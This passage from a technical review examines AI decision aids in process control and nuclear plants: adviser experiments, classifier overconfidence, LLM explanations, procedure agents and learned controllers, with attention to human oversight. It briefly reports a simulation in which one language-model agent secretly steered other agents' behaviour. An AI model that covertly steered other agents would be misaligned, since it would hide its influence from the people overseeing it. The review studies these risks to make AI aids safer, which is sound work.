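Amazu and colleagues describe the measure in the last row as a survival time, since participants were supposed to keep the reactor under control for 18 minutes, or 1,080 seconds. By that definition, the group with the adviser did worse by 108 seconds, although the difference could be due to chance. This row is the easiest to misread because Mietkiewicz and colleagues call the measure a response time, which suggests that shorter is better.

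Some responses were also much slower than average. In scenario 1, the standard deviation of the time taken to switch to manual was 131 seconds with the adviser, compared with 46 seconds without it. Given that average and spread, at least one person with the adviser must have taken nearly four minutes.

Part of the benefit may have come from an earlier warning. The adviser could identify the cause of a problem before the alarm sounded, according to a companion paper, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024). People without the adviser might have reacted almost as quickly to a simple alarm that compared the controller's mode with the nitrogen flow. Testing a third group with that alarm but no recommendations would show how much the advice itself contributed.

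Faster action also made little difference to whether people succeeded. Amazu and colleagues found no significant difference in failure rates between people with and without the adviser in any scenario. In scenario 1, almost everyone in both groups succeeded, so there was little room for improvement. The adviser did reduce the number of alarms in the first two scenarios and the severity of the consequences in the second.

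### What happened to workload and awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues state in their abstract that the adviser can reduce cognitive workload, but their measurements give little support for this. The overall NASA-TLX workload score did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.59). Only one of its six parts, frustration, was significantly lower with the adviser. If the six ratings were independent, at least one would differ this much by chance about one time in four.

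The researchers also cite a lower heart rate in the group with the adviser. That comparison covered 31 people and did not adjust for individual differences. The result was borderline in one test (*p* = 0.05) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.09). People appear to have found the task less frustrating with the adviser, but there is no good evidence that it was less demanding.

The two measures of situation awareness gave different results. People with the adviser scored significantly lower on SPAM, in which they answered questions during the task. They scored lower on questions about monitoring and intervening, but not significantly differently on planning. Self-ratings on SART did not differ significantly. Probe questions and self-ratings often disagree in this way.

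However, the groups in the SPAM comparison answered the questions at different times. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Experiment data* that the group with the adviser answered right after specific actions, while other groups answered at set times, mainly after 6, 8 and 12 minutes. Someone who has just acted may be distracted by the next suggestion, or may know the plant unusually well at that moment, so the difference in timing could have exaggerated or hidden the loss of awareness.

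The loss is still plausible. Eye-tracking showed that people with the adviser focused more on its suggestions than on the procedures, and the students in the tube rupture experiment also noticed fewer readings when they used a computer-based procedure. A stronger test would ask both groups the same questions at the same points in the fault.

### Why the companion paper reports higher awareness

Abbas and colleagues claim in their abstract and conclusion that the adviser increased situation awareness, but in their results the group that used it scored lower on two measures of situation awareness, SART and SPAM. The people were essentially the same as in the main paper. The abstract lists 47 participants, but the groups of 23 and 25 add up to 48.

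The confusion probably comes from mixing two comparisons. People with the adviser had lower awareness than those without it, but among those who had it, people who followed its suggested values more closely tended to have higher SPAM scores.

Both results can be true. Suppose awareness scores average 70 for people without the adviser, 60 for those who follow it closely, and 50 for those who follow it loosely. Closer following then goes with higher awareness, even though both groups with the adviser score lower than the group without it. The correlation also does not show that following advice improves awareness, because a capable student may both understand the plant better and set the values more accurately.

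Abbas and colleagues cite self-ratings from SART as evidence of higher awareness, but the main paper found no significant difference on any of SART's ten items. Judging by both papers, awareness probably fell, though the timing of the questions leaves some doubt.

### Why the experiment cannot measure over-reliance

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that over-reliance may explain the lower awareness. But they did not deliberately include any wrong advice, so they could not observe how often people would follow it.

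The adviser made one brief mistake in scenario 2, when it first diagnosed a control valve fault. It checked again ten seconds later and corrected the diagnosis to a failed nitrogen supply. This is a poor test of over-reliance because people had so little time to act on the mistake. Acting on it would also have been a useful step, since both faults required switching the nitrogen valve to manual.

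Another measure in the companion paper has a related weakness. Abbas and colleagues calculated the gap between each participant's setting and the value the learned program suggested, treating the suggestion as ideal. This is reasonable when the program is right, and can reveal under-reliance, but it would count a correct override as a human error if the program were wrong.

In a proper test, researchers could make the nitrogen flow sensor read low while the real flow stayed normal. The readings would conflict as they do in scenario 1, so the adviser might blame the control valve and recommend raising the flow. Following that advice would raise the pressure in a tank that was working normally, but a participant who checked the pressure first would see that it had not fallen. Researchers could then count how many participants checked and how many noticed the contradiction.

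Measuring precisely how often people follow wrong advice would require more participants. If 11 of 25 people followed it (44%, close to the 43% in the first AutoCAMS experiment), the true rate could plausibly be from about 24% to 65%.

### Should people use the adviser only when time is short?

The adviser saved time but seemed to reduce operators' awareness, so Mietkiewicz and colleagues propose using it when operators do not have time for the ordinary procedures. With more time, operators would work through the procedures and understand the plant better. The tube rupture calculation supports the general idea, since an aid prevents more failures when many crews would otherwise be too slow.

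The experiment does not test this proposal directly, because it did not vary the time people had for the same fault. The closest evidence comes from comparing scenarios, and it is mixed. Scenario 2 fits the proposal well, because the tank was losing pressure, the backup was slow to start, and the adviser helped people switch to it much sooner. In scenario 3, an alarm flood left people little attention for long procedures, yet the adviser brought no clear gain.

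The type of action required may be a better explanation. Switching to a backup supply is a single step that takes seconds once someone knows about it, while keeping a reactor cool requires repeated adjustments as the temperature changes. Abbas and colleagues observed that people had difficulty following the learned program's suggestions precisely during the alarm flood, and noted that the program could adjust the controls faster than a person. Advice is a poor fit for this kind of task because the operator, who is already overloaded, has to act on each new suggestion.

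The wider experiment also suggests a simpler way to help during a flood. It had 92 participants in four groups, each with one more form of support than the last. Amazu and colleagues estimated the chance of success in scenario 3 using a Bayesian network and logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors to predict a yes-or-no outcome.

| Support | Success in scenario 3, Bayesian network | Success in scenario 3, logistic regression |
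|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures, no alarm prioritisation | 22% | 31% |
| Alarm prioritisation added | 52% | 38% |
| Procedures moved to the screen | 36% | 43% |
| Adviser added | 31% | 45% |

The models rank the groups differently, so they do not show that the adviser made people perform worse. In the direct comparison, failure rates fell significantly when the researchers added alarm prioritisation (*p* = 0.034), but did not change significantly with the two later additions. A plant with many irrelevant alarms should probably fix those before it buys an adviser.

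Limiting the adviser to urgent events also creates practical problems. An operator in trouble may be slow to recognize that time is short. The adviser's ten-minute forecast could be used to trigger recommendations automatically, for example only when the tank is predicted to reach a limit within five minutes. Operators would still need regular practice with the adviser so that they don't have to learn to judge its advice during an emergency.

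It would be better to keep the warning available at all times and restrict only the recommendation. The operator would learn immediately that the controller's mode and the nitrogen flow did not match, and would work out the cause unless time was running out. This might keep much of the gain in speed while still letting operators practise diagnosis, though nobody has tested it in this plant.

### Predicting when an operator will fail

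Help could also depend on how well the operator is coping. Amazu and colleagues investigated whether ordinary control-room records could reveal this, since eye trackers and brain sensors may be too intrusive for daily work. They used data from 87 participants, including how many alarms sounded, how many the person acknowledged, how many plant displays they opened and how quickly they acted.

The study's Bayesian network classified 89.5% of outcomes correctly. In an average test set of 82 runs, 23 ended in failure. The model identified about 18 of those, missed 5, and wrongly predicted failure in 3 or 4 of the 59 successful runs.

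Most of the failures happened in scenario 3. Judging by the model's own success estimates, a rule that predicted failure in that scenario and success in the other two would be right about 82% of the time. The records of behaviour add useful information, but much of the model's accuracy comes from knowing which fault the person faced.

Some of the information also arrives too late to help. The number of alarms was the best predictor, but it is counted over the whole run, and a plant already out of control sets off more alarms. In scenario 3, the response time is the time of the last action before the temperature spikes, so it is known only after the spike. A fair test of prediction would use only the data available after, say, five minutes.

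The adviser improved the time taken to switch to manual more than anything else, but that time had no predictive value in either model. The large reductions in reaction time are therefore weak evidence that the adviser made the simulated plant safer, although speed may still matter in a real plant.

Abbas and colleagues moved closer to real-time prediction with a hidden Markov model, which uses a sequence of observable events to infer a state that cannot be observed directly. Their model used plant readings, alarms and the operator's actions to infer whether the operator was likely to fail. It was 95.8% accurate in scenario 3, and in sample cases it predicted failure well in advance. However, the study had fewer than 50 participants, so one or two people can change that figure by several percentage points, and the paper does not describe a test on people whose data were not used to build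 the model.

False warnings would be a larger problem in a real control room, where failure is much rarer than in these scenarios. Suppose operators failed in 1% of upsets and the Bayesian network performed as well as it did in the experiment. In 10,000 upsets, it would warn of about 78 failures and give about 580 false warnings, so only about 12% of its warnings would be right. That might be acceptable if the response to a warning were to send a colleague to the console, but such a warning would be a weak reason to take control away from the operator.

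Abbas and colleagues propose help ranging from extra advice to automatic control, and the operator would have to confirm before the machine takes over. This protects the operator's authority, but the request would come just after the system had predicted that the operator could not cope. The operator may approve without checking or may not answer at all. A supervisor could decide instead, though Abbas and colleagues point out that this raises ethical questions about disclosing an operator's condition.

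The system could also mistake an operator's disagreement for a loss of control, because the logged data include the gap between the operator's setting and the learned program's suggestion. If an operator rightly rejected bad advice, the system might respond by offering more of it.

Abbas and colleagues have not tested this kind of triggered help on participants. A useful experiment would run the prediction for everyone but help only a random half of the participants predicted to fail. Comparing the two halves would show whether the help prevented failures, which prediction accuracy alone cannot show. The trial should also include some wrong predictions and some wrong advice, because the people receiving help would have the least time to notice either.

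## AI diagnosis and procedure aids for nuclear crews

The formaldehyde adviser ran only in a simulator, but staff at most US nuclear plants already use AI software to search and sort documents. Tools that diagnose faults or follow a procedure are still mostly research prototypes, and their published tests provide little evidence of how licensed crews would use them.

### What US plants use today

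Almost all of the 94 operating US reactors gained access to AI tools in 2026, and most had begun to use them, according to *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* report. The start-up Atomic Canyon released the most widely available tool, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), that August. It developed NIVA with the Nuclear Energy Institute, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026).

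World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes the two assistants NIVA launched with. One answers questions using regulations, standards and technical reports. The other finds past events that resemble the one a user describes, even if the wording differs. Plants piloted both for six months.

Another supplier, Nuclearn, works with more than 65 US companies. According to its product page, its software sorts condition reports (the notes staff write when they find a defect) and looks for trends in them.

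None of these tools controls a reactor, and Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects operating decisions to keep requiring people for the foreseeable future. But the software is moving closer to diagnosis. Atomic Canyon plans to pilot a troubleshooting assistant later in 2026. EPRI (2026), which leads that part of the project, says the assistant is meant for AI-assisted problem diagnosis.

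A search tool could help prevent an accident even if it is no use during one. At Three Mile Island, the crew throttled injection within minutes and had no time to look up old reports. But instructors had 18 months to learn from a similar event at Davis-Besse, and a tool that searches by meaning might have found it for them if someone had filed a good description. The benefits are still mostly unproven. Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* reports that the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California hopes to cut document searches from hours to seconds.

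### Classifiers and the event they have never seen

After Three Mile Island, US plants adopted emergency procedures that start from symptoms. Abnormal operating procedures, which crews use for less serious faults, usually cover one event each, so someone must still identify the event. A large plant has many of these procedures, and Cho and Lee (2026) point out in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* that choosing the wrong one, or choosing too late, can let a fault grow into an emergency.

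A classifier tries to make this choice from plant data. Developers run a simulator through each known event many times, label the recordings, and train a neural network to tell them apart. In use, the network gives each event *i* a score *z*ᵢ. Many classifiers convert the scores to probabilities with the formula

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ).

Suppose a classifier can identify only three events and gives them scores of 4, 1 and 0. The probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so it reports the first event. The calculation takes a fraction of a second, and most of the delay comes from waiting for the symptoms to develop.

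The probabilities always add up to 100% across the events in the training data, so an event outside that list still gets one of the known labels. The probability for that label can even be high, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. If the readings fit all three events badly and the scores fall to 0, −3 and −4, the first event still gets a probability of 93.6%.

Engineers call this the closed-set assumption, and *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) gives it as a reason such classifiers are unsuitable for safety-related work. In nuclear fault diagnosis, *Analysis and Applications of Deep Learning with Finite Samples* (2023) warns that classifiers often assign unknown faults to known classes with too much confidence. It recommends open-set methods, which can also report a fault as unknown.

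Another approach is to measure the classifier's uncertainty. Reddy, Gursel and colleagues (2024) did this for a model that identifies incidents such as human errors, using data from a physical test bed. One of their measures, entropy, is high when the probabilities are spread evenly. It would miss the example above, where the classifier is confident and wrong. They also used mutual information, which can detect disagreement between several versions of a model:

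mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions.

If one version gives event A 95% and another gives event B 95%, each prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, but the average of the two is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit. The difference, 0.71 bits, is the mutual information, and it suggests that neither version's confidence is reliable. If both versions make the same mistake, the mutual information is zero.

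Designers can let a classifier report "unknown" fairly often, because wrongly reporting a fault as unknown leaves the crew to diagnose the plant without the aid, whereas a confident wrong label can send them into the wrong procedure.

Cho and Lee accept that classifiers can behave unpredictably outside their training data, react badly to faulty sensors and perform worse on a real plant than on a simulator. They therefore designed a screen that lets operators question the diagnosis. It shows the following information:

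- the most likely event and its procedure number, with other candidates and their confidence levels one click away
- the time left before the reactor would shut down automatically
- a plant diagram coloured by how much each system contributed to the diagnosis
- a table showing which of the procedure's entry conditions the plant meets
- a warning if a sensor used in the diagnosis seems faulty.

The design has two weak points. The operator first sees a single diagnosis, although Cho and Lee want to avoid presenting one confirmed answer, and a busy operator may never open the alternatives. The sensor warning appears only when the software finds a fault, so if the sensor check misses a fault or stops working, the operator sees the same blank space as when every sensor is healthy. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled the crew in a similar way. Showing when the software last checked each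 sensor, and the result, would reduce this problem.

### Physics finds the fault, and a language model explains it

*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes a system that keeps diagnosis separate from explanation. PRO-AID, a program developed at Argonne National Laboratory, makes the diagnosis using equations for how healthy equipment behaves. Each equation links several sensor readings. The difference between its two sides, called the residual, should stay close to zero, and a larger residual means that a sensor or a piece of equipment has a fault.

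They demonstrated it on a test loop that purifies liquid sodium, a coolant for some advanced reactors. A heat exchanger in the loop passes heat from a hot stream to a cold one. If the streams flow at the same rate and the hot one cools by 100 °C, the cold one should warm by about 100 °C. The facility's staff added a false 10 °C to the thermometer reading at the hot stream's outlet. In this simplified example, the hot stream would seem to cool by only 90 °C, leaving a residual of 10 °C.

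A single residual cannot show which reading is wrong, so PRO-AID compares several. In the test, five equations went out of balance. All five used the altered thermometer, while each of the three other thermometers was missing from at least one. Two flow values also appeared in all five, so those equations alone could not rule them out. PRO-AID compares the whole pattern, including the equations that stay in balance, with the pattern each possible fault would produce, and in this test only a fault in the altered thermometer matched.

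Detection took about a minute because the program waited until a residual was too large to be measurement noise. A second program then passed the relevant facts about the sensors, equations and faults to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The operator could ask for the diagnosis, ask free-form questions about it, or request an analysis of one sensor's recent readings.

Argonne's press release claimed that this arrangement "acts to eliminate hallucinations", according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*. Hallucinations are false statements that a language model presents as fact. The arrangement should reduce them because GPT-4 does not have to invent a diagnosis, but Dave and colleagues did not measure how often its answers were wrong.

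Their printed examples show why they should have. GPT-4 correctly called the altered thermometer faulty and a second one healthy. But it described both as having a rising average, a growing spread and falling spectral entropy (a measure of how irregular a signal is). It also wrote that the healthy thermometer's readings were becoming less consistent. The main difference was that the changes in the faulty one were sudden. An operator who read only the commentary on the healthy thermometer could reasonably have suspected that it was faulty too.

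PRO-AID has an important advantage over a classifier when an event is unfamiliar. Its equations describe a healthy plant, so a fault nobody has listed may still produce readings that do not fit them, even if the program cannot identify the fault. But the equations may stop being valid in an accident. An equation that assumed liquid water throughout the circuit would have been wrong at Three Mile Island once the coolant boiled. The mismatch between the readings and the equation would have revealed a problem, but the program might have diagnosed the wrong cause.

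Other projects rely on the language model to different degrees. In *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025), the language model can pass questions to separate diagnostic tools, and it performed well on 60 test queries about a nuclear application. The assistant in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) sends an operator's question and live readings together to the language model GPT-4o. The operator can ask it whether raising the reactor's power is safe. Argonne's separation is safer for a question like that, because engineers can test the equations without testing every way a language model might answer.

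PRO-AID had not reached a commercial nuclear plant by April 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Slashdot summarised.

### Agents that follow the written procedure

Once the crew has a diagnosis, it has to work through the procedure. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage system that supports this work in control rooms where operators use screens instead of panels.

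1. A classifier reads 33 plant measurements and names the event.
2. A second program finds the matching procedure and links each step to the screens and buttons the operator will need.
3. A simulated operator, built from a psychological model of memory, attention and movement, works through those steps to estimate how long a person would take.
4. A language model estimates the chance of a human error, given conditions such as the difficulty of the task.
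5. A "safety gate" combines the estimates. If the risk is low, the system may help the operator navigate the screens. If it is high, the system may only suggest actions, with an explanation of the risk, and a person must approve them.

The third stage produces a range of times by assuming a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 0.28, somewhat wider than the spread among the Halden crews. If the simulated operator takes a median of 7 minutes and has 10 available, the chance of being too slow is 1 − Φ(ln(10/7) / 0.28), or about 10%.

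The fourth stage takes up to 150 seconds. This is fast enough to help a crew choose the procedure for a tube rupture, which took the Halden crews about seven minutes in the simple version. It is too slow to help a crew decide to close a block valve, because most of the crews with a correct indicator ordered the closure within 30 seconds.

A larger problem is that the gate estimates whether the operator will make a mistake but doesn't catch the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier names the wrong event, the later stages will find the buttons for the wrong procedure and accurately predict how long the operator will need to press them. Human approval is then the main defence, but the gate requires it when it estimates that the operator is overloaded, which is when the operator is least able to check. Approval by a colleague with a lighter workload would be a better safeguard.

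Park, McComb and colleagues (2026), in *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures*, constrain a language model more directly. Their agent carries out the procedure itself in a simulator. It can choose from only 25 actions, such as starting a pump or moving to the next step, and a separate program checks each choice before it reaches the simulated plant. The log records the procedure step, the action, the reason for accepting or rejecting it, and the plant's state before and after. The model's explanation is logged only as supporting information, which is sensible because the recorded changes show what happened even if the explanation is wrong.

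In a small demonstration, the checking program accepted two actions and rejected four. Some rejections were clearly right, such as refusing to set a valve to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Others are more doubtful. The program blocked a reactor shutdown because the current step did not call for one, but operators often shut a reactor down early as a precaution, as most Halden crews did. This kind of check can therefore block good actions that the procedure's author did not anticipate.

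The program also rejected the agent's choice of a branch at step 2.3 because it found no valid path. An illustration of the researchers' earlier system shows such a path for when the feedwater flow has not recovered, so the digital procedure may have lacked a link that the written one contained. The digital procedure had 99 items and 85 links. Connecting 99 items requires at least 98 links, so it must have been in at least 14 separate pieces. Some gaps may be harmless, but developers would have to check every branch before a crew could rely on the procedure.

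### Who has tried these systems

None of the tests in the table involved licensed operators.

| System | What produces the diagnosis | What checks it | Reported time | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Lee's diagnosis screen | Classifier | Sensor checks, procedure entry conditions and the operator | None | Working screen, no participants |
| PRO-AID with GPT-4 | Physics equations | Comparison of several residuals | About a minute to detect the fault | One false sensor reading in a real sodium loop, no participants |
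| NuHF-Claw | Classifier | Human approval when estimated risk is high | Under 150 seconds for the error estimate | Full-scope simulator, three or six graduate students |
| Park and colleagues' agent | Language model that reads the simulator's state | List of allowed actions and a digital procedure | None | Software only, no participants |

The NuHF-Claw paper gives the number of students in its test as three in one place and six in another. Six seems more likely, because the paper reports about three hours of data from sessions of 20 to 40 minutes, and three people could have produced at most two hours.

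The students carried out a planned reactor shutdown, and Xiao and colleagues compared their times and workload ratings with the simulated operator's predictions. They did not compare students with and without the aid, so the test does not show that the system helps anyone. The results support the claim that the software can predict how long a routine task takes, but not the broader claim that it makes emergencies safer.

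Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used three language-model agents to play the roles of the Three Mile Island crew. The simulated crew took an average of 134.8 minutes to correct its diagnosis, close to the 138 minutes the real crew took.

This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers wrote the crew's typical behaviour into the agents' instructions. Another agent watched for "historically implausible recovery" and secretly steered the crew back when it occurred, which discouraged the agents from solving the problem too early. The simulation also ended after about 150 minutes. Even with this help, it passed only 43.5% of the researchers' realism checks. Simulated crews may help find software faults before a trial, but they cannot show whether real operators would notice a wrong diagnosis.

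*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tests language models on the questions that future operators must answer. A high score would be evidence of knowledge about reactors, but the examination does not measure what a crew does with a model's advice.

### How one bad sensor could produce a convincing mistake

In this example with invented figures, a pressurised-water reactor is at full power and its pressuriser is 55% full. Three sensors measure the pressuriser's level, but the level controller and an AI aid both use the same one. That sensor fails, and its reading falls to 15% over two minutes. The controller responds by pumping in more water.

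The aid's classifier now receives two signs of a coolant leak, a falling level reading and a rising flow of added water, and reports a leak with 93% confidence. A language model then generates an explanation that the plant is losing coolant, citing both signs and naming the leak procedure. But the two signs are not independent, because the false level reading caused the controller to add the water. A check for hallucinations would miss this problem, since both readings are in the plant's data.

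The true level is rising by one percentage point a minute. At 92%, the protection system will shut the reactor down using the two healthy sensors, which leaves the crew 37 minutes. If the crew follows the wrong advice, it might start the leak procedure after five minutes, close the normal outlet and start another pump. If the level then rises by three points a minute, the shutdown will come after about 16 minutes in total, leaving the crew less than half the original time to discover the error.

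| Safeguard | What it would reveal | Likely time | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the three level sensors | Two of them contradict the third | Seconds for a program, under a minute for an operator who looks | A fault that affects all three |
| Physics check | More water is going in, but the measured level is falling | About a minute | A real leak would cause the same mismatch |
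| Independent crew member | The pressure is not falling and no water is collecting in the sump | Several minutes | Reading the aid's explanation first |
| Symptom-based procedure | The coolant is well below its boiling point and the core does not need extra water | Several minutes to about 20 | Starting it too late, or relying on the failed sensor |

Only the time for the physics check comes from an experiment with a false sensor reading, which was done at Argonne. The times for the crew member and the procedure are rough estimates based on the Halden tube ruptures.

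Comparing the sensors is the best safeguard here because it is fast and needs no diagnosis. The aid should compare them before the readings reach the classifier. The physics check needs a second equation to tell a failed sensor from a leak, such as one linking the level to the pressure. A leak tends to lower the pressure, whereas a rising level squeezes the steam and tends to raise it.

The crew member may be slower than the aid but can use evidence it lacks, such as a report from a colleague near the pipes. The symptom-based procedure is likely to be the slowest, especially if the crew starts it only after the reactor shuts down. It would still limit the damage, because a crew following it would stop adding water even if they still believed there was a leak.

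In this failure, Cho and Lee's screen should warn about the sensor, but if its table used the failed reading, it could also mark the leak procedure's low-level condition as met. NuHF-Claw might prompt the operator for approval and display a plausible reason to grant it. Park and colleagues' checking program would accept the wrong steps as long as they belonged to the procedure in use.

Comparing level sensors would not have helped at Three Mile Island. The pressurizer gauge was accurate, so extra sensors would have shown the same level and made the crew more confident in their mistaken conclusion.

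### Whether explanations expose errors or hide them

An explanation helps an operator detect an error if it points to something the operator can check independently, such as "The diagnosis depends on level sensor 1, and sensors 2 and 3 disagree with it." A paragraph about how a leak lowers the level and raises the flow of added water doesn't help, because it repeats what the operator already knows and makes the false reading seem to fit a coherent story.

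A good argument for explanations is that an operator who sees the reasons for a diagnosis can look for a weak step, while one who receives only a label has to accept it, reject it or start from the beginning. Dave and colleagues cite research suggesting that operators naturally test whether a diagnosis fits the symptoms. However, the AutoCAMS students often opened the contradicting readings and still followed the wrong diagnosis, so showing people evidence does not guarantee that they use it. The Halden displays of a software agent's activity also brought no clear benefit.

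Explanations could also make people more willing to accept all advice, good or bad. In a hypothetical example, operators accept 80% of correct diagnoses and 40% of wrong ones without explanations, and 90% and 57% with them. By a standard measure from signal detection theory, their ability to tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones has not changed.

| Per 100 events | Aid wrong 5% of the time | Aid wrong 20% of the time |
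|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses rejected, without explanations | 19 | 16 |
| Correct diagnoses rejected, with explanations | 9.5 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted, without explanations | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted, with explanations | 2.9 | 11.4 |

Even this kind of explanation can be worthwhile when the aid is reliable. If the aid is wrong 5% of the time, the explanation prevents about 11 rejections of correct diagnoses for every extra wrong diagnosis the crew accepts. If the aid is wrong 20% of the time, perhaps because an accident has damaged some sensors, the explanation prevents only about 2.4. Accepting a wrong diagnosis usually does more harm than rejecting a correct one, because a crew that rejects the aid's diagnosis can still find the fault itself. Persuasive explanations are therefore most dangerous in accidents that make the aid less reliable, which are also those in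 which crews would most want help.

A trial that includes only correct diagnoses would make both kinds of explanation look successful, because both would increase acceptance. Cho and Lee plan to test their screen with operators on a plant simulator. They could include some runs in which a sensor fails and the aid names the wrong procedure, and give half the crews a written explanation and the other half a list of the readings that support and contradict the diagnosis. They could then compare the displays by counting the crews that enter the wrong procedure and timing how long the others take to reject it.

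## Learning controllers that act on chemical plants and reactors

Unlike a system that only makes recommendations, a controller that moves valves or control rods can do harm without a person acting on its mistakes. A few learned controllers have now operated real equipment. One has run a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant, and another has adjusted the power of a small research reactor in Indiana. Both worked close to normal conditions, so they show how engineers can confine a learned controller but give little evidence about what happens when it has to stop.

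### A distillation column that operators ran by hand

A distillation column separates liquids by heating them until the one with the lower boiling point evaporates. At this plant, then owned by the chemical company JSR, the two main substances had similar boiling points, so the separation needed careful control. The column also ran on waste heat, and rain or snow could disrupt it by suddenly changing the air temperature. Ordinary automatic controllers could not control it well enough, so operators judged how far to open the valves and entered the settings themselves.

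The control-system company Yokogawa (2022) describes how it and JSR introduced a reinforcement learning controller in four steps. The controller had to keep the product within specification and the liquid at a suitable level while using as much waste heat as possible.

1. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information, and the program learned by trial and error on it.
2. They tested the resulting controller on past operating data, including how it responded when problems had occurred.
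3. They gave it live readings and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions.
4. They connected it to the valves through the plant's existing control system.

The existing control system continued to run the rest of the process. The companies kept the interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment, and planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. The controller then ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators monitored it, and the companies say that "basically, no human intervention was required", so there may have been a few small interventions.

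The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown. In March 2023 the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, agreed to adopt the controller for regular use, according to Yokogawa (2023). By then it had worked for almost a year, while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. The plant used 40% less steam than under manual control, and engineers did not have to replace the model after they modified the plant.

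These are the companies' own results, and neither announcement gives a count of interlock trips or describes a jammed valve or failed sensor. The companies report no problems during the year, but if problems occur at random, a year without one is consistent with a true rate of up to about three a year. The trial is good evidence that a learned controller can handle changing weather, but weak evidence about how it would handle abnormal events.

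Yokogawa also offers two forms of AI with less authority. In one, the program enters the set points, and ordinary controllers move the valves. In the other, it only suggests set points to an operator. The column needed the most automated form because no ordinary controller could do the job, but at most plants a designer could choose any of the three.

### A research reactor with the output of ten microwave ovens

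Canada's CANDU power reactors already control their power automatically with a regulating system built from many proportional controllers, as *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. A proportional controller follows a fixed rule, making a correction in proportion to the error. The test at Purdue University's PUR-1 reactor was new because the controller was located in another state and, in the second stage, used a learned model.

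PUR-1 is a teaching and research reactor with a licensed power of 10 kilowatts, according to Curtiss-Wright's *Digital Control System Purdue University*. That is roughly 1/300,000 of the heat output of a large power reactor. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes a water-cooled core with three control rods, in which the water circulates naturally, without pumps. The reactor suits this kind of test because its controls are entirely digital. In Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026), the reactor's supervisor says staff can now read its power to a fraction of a watt.

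Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) describes a test in which computers in Idaho calculated how to move an auxiliary control rod in a reactor in Indiana. The computers and the reactor exchanged data through a cloud service in Virginia. The researchers first used a digital control loop that made the adjustments automatically. They then made the loop more autonomous by adding a reinforcement learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics.

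The announcement does not give the size of the power changes, but they were probably small, because it describes fine-tuning to reduce small fluctuations and hold the reactor steady. Nobody at Purdue moved the rods by hand during the demonstration, but the announcement does not explain what the operators were doing or when they would have stepped in.

The reactor's own safety system could override the remote controller. *Designing a Digital Control System for Purdue University* (Ray, 2016) lists design criteria that required the rods to drop fully into the core in under a second after a shutdown signal. PUR-1 also produces little heat after a shutdown. Decay heat starts at about 6% or 7% of a reactor's previous power, which is at most 700 watts at PUR-1 but about 200 megawatts at a large plant. The test shows that a remote program can safely make fine adjustments to a very small reactor,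 but a large plant would still need a crew or automatic equipment to keep it cool after the rods dropped.

### Learned control of simulated reactors

*ISNPS Tech Report 105* describes a reinforcement learning program that moved the control rods during the simulated start-up of a sodium-cooled microreactor, a very small power reactor. The program kept the rods within 1.6% of their target positions while the power and sodium temperature rose smoothly.

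Reactor start-up is easier for a controller to learn than emergency response because engineers know in advance where the rods should be. In an emergency, the right action depends on which equipment has failed and whether the readings are accurate, so the controller needs practice with many combinations of faults. The simulator it trains on also has to reproduce the symptoms of those faults correctly, which the simulator used to train the Three Mile Island crew could not do.

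Many studies of reactor control also use point kinetics, a simplified model that ignores how the neutron population varies across the core. A controller can perform well on such a model while creating a hot spot that the model cannot represent. The University of Michigan's *reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* (2025) reports that a learned controller outperformed a conventional one in simulation, but that the method still needs extensive validation in more realistic conditions.

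*Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model, with 360 million parameters, that receives a request for a change in power and writes out the rod movements as numbers. A simulator carries out the movements, and the run succeeds if the final power is close enough to the target. Judging the result makes more sense than checking whether the model copied a particular set of movements, because different sets can produce the same power.

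The model came within 1% of the target power in 6% of runs when trained on 1,000 examples and in 92% when trained on 100,000. After the researchers adapted it to a second simulator, it succeeded in over 94% of runs.

The remaining 8% of runs matter if the model acts alone. The researchers tested each version with 2,000 runs, so the best one missed the 1% band about 160 times. None of its errors exceeded 10%, but 2,000 runs show only that the true rate of such errors is below about 0.15%. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, writes that nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. Showing that rate by testing would take about 3 million runs without a failure, and the result would still apply only to the simulator.

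| System | What it moved | Source of its behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
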